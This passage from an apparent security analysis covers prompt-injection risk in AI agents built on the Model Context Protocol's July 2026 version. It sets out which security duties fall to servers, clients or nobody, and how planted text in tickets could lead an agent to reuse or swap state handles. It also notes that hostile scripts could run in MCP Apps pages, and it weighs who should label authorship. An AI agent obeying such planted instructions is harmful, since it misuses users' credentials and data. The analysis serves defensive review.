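For more detailed standards, the Australian Signals Directorate refers readers to the US standards agency NIST and to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. These include NIST's zero trust architecture, in which a system checks each request instead of relying on its place in the network, and OWASP's 2026 list of risks for agentic applications. Zero trust helps with stolen credentials but is less useful against planted text, because the misled agent makes its request under a valid identity. The directorate also warns that OWASP's 2025 list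 for language models and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks focus on the models and may miss attacks specific to agents.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) lists failures to distinguish input from instructions as one category of threat, and badly designed trust boundaries and privileges as another. These categories can remind a reviewer to look for both problems, but they can't replace a list of who writes to each source.

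### What the July specification leaves to operators

MCP's July 2026 version divides security duties between servers and clients, and it uses words of different strength for each. "Must" marks a requirement, while "should" marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason.

| Party | Duties in the Model Context Protocol specification | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls, sanitise outputs | Must |
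| Client | Ask before sensitive operations, show inputs to the user, validate results, set time limits, keep logs | Should |
| Nobody | Identify who wrote the content, decide which tools may share a session, restrict commands after the agent reads outside text | None |

Whoever deploys the agent is responsible for the last row. The server's duty to sanitise outputs doesn't cover it, because a server can remove hidden characters from a ticket but can't determine whether a visible repair step is legitimate.

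The new version also changes how servers keep state between calls. Previously, a server could link the calls on one connection through a protocol session. Now a server that needs to keep state returns a handle, such as a basket number, and the model includes it in later calls. The handle is an ordinary string in the model's context, where planted text can imitate or replace it.

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, warns that an attacker who plants or reads a handle may hold a valid credential. That is true if the server accepts the handle without checking who is calling. The specification advises servers with user accounts to check the caller's permission every time, which would stop a stranger from using a stolen handle. But the check would still pass if text in a ticket led the agent to use the handle of a different basket belonging to the same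 user. The operator has to find out whether each server makes the check, and what could happen if the agent used the wrong handle even with the check in place.

Companies can now block a particular tool at a central gateway more easily, because each request over the web now includes its method and tool name in the headers and the gateway doesn't have to read the rest of the message. But the headers don't show what the agent read earlier, so a gateway meant to block writes after the agent reads a stranger's ticket needs its own record of the agent's session. The new version helps a little by describing how requests can carry a trace identifier, which lets an operator connect the log entries from one task.

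Servers can also supply interactive pages for the host to display, through an extension called MCP Apps. Kale points out that an attacker could store a hostile script through one of the server's tools, and that the script would run when somebody views the page. The host limits the damage by showing these pages in a restricted frame. The review should still cover what the host displays as well as what the model reads, because these pages are another way for outside content to act without the model following an instruction.

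The network company Akamai credits the July version with eliminating protocol session hijacking, unsolicited prompts from servers and weak authentication methods. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the overall effect as a shift of critical responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators. Responsibility for recording who wrote the content has shifted little, because earlier versions didn't record it either.

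### Who should be responsible?

The data service has the best information about who wrote each piece of text. An error tracker can distinguish text that came from a visitor's browser from text in its own template, and it could mark the difference once for all its customers. Sentry's reasons for declining to filter its events are a good argument against making the service judge whether text is dangerous, but the service should still label who supplied the text, which it can often do without guessing.

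The host's maker can best enforce a rule, because the host handles both the outside text and the proposed command. A safe default in one coding assistant would also protect thousands of companies that will never carry out a review. Anthropic holds that users who trust a folder have accepted the risk, which is more persuasive when they knew what the risk was. But the host's maker can't know that Fernway's support channel contains customers' emails.

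Only the model's developer can reduce the success rate of attacks for everyone at once, and recent models show how far that rate can fall. But a developer can't promise that a model will resist every text an attacker might write. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

The deploying organisation chose to combine the tools, benefits from the result and can find out who writes to its own sources. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk for their agents in written policies. The argument against leaving everything to the deployer is that a small company may have no security team, and even a large one can't add author labels that a service doesn't provide or change a host whose code it can't see.

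It would be sensible for each party to do the work that only it can do well. Services would label who wrote each piece of text, hosts would enforce limits based on those labels, and model developers would publish how often their models resist attacks in realistic settings. Deploying organisations would decide which data sources and actions an agent may combine. At present, services rarely supply the labels and ordinary hosts wouldn't act on them, so deploying organisations have to do most of the work. Fernway, for example, had to find out manually that its server errors quote hotel guests, although the software that wrote those errors had received the guests' text in a separate field.
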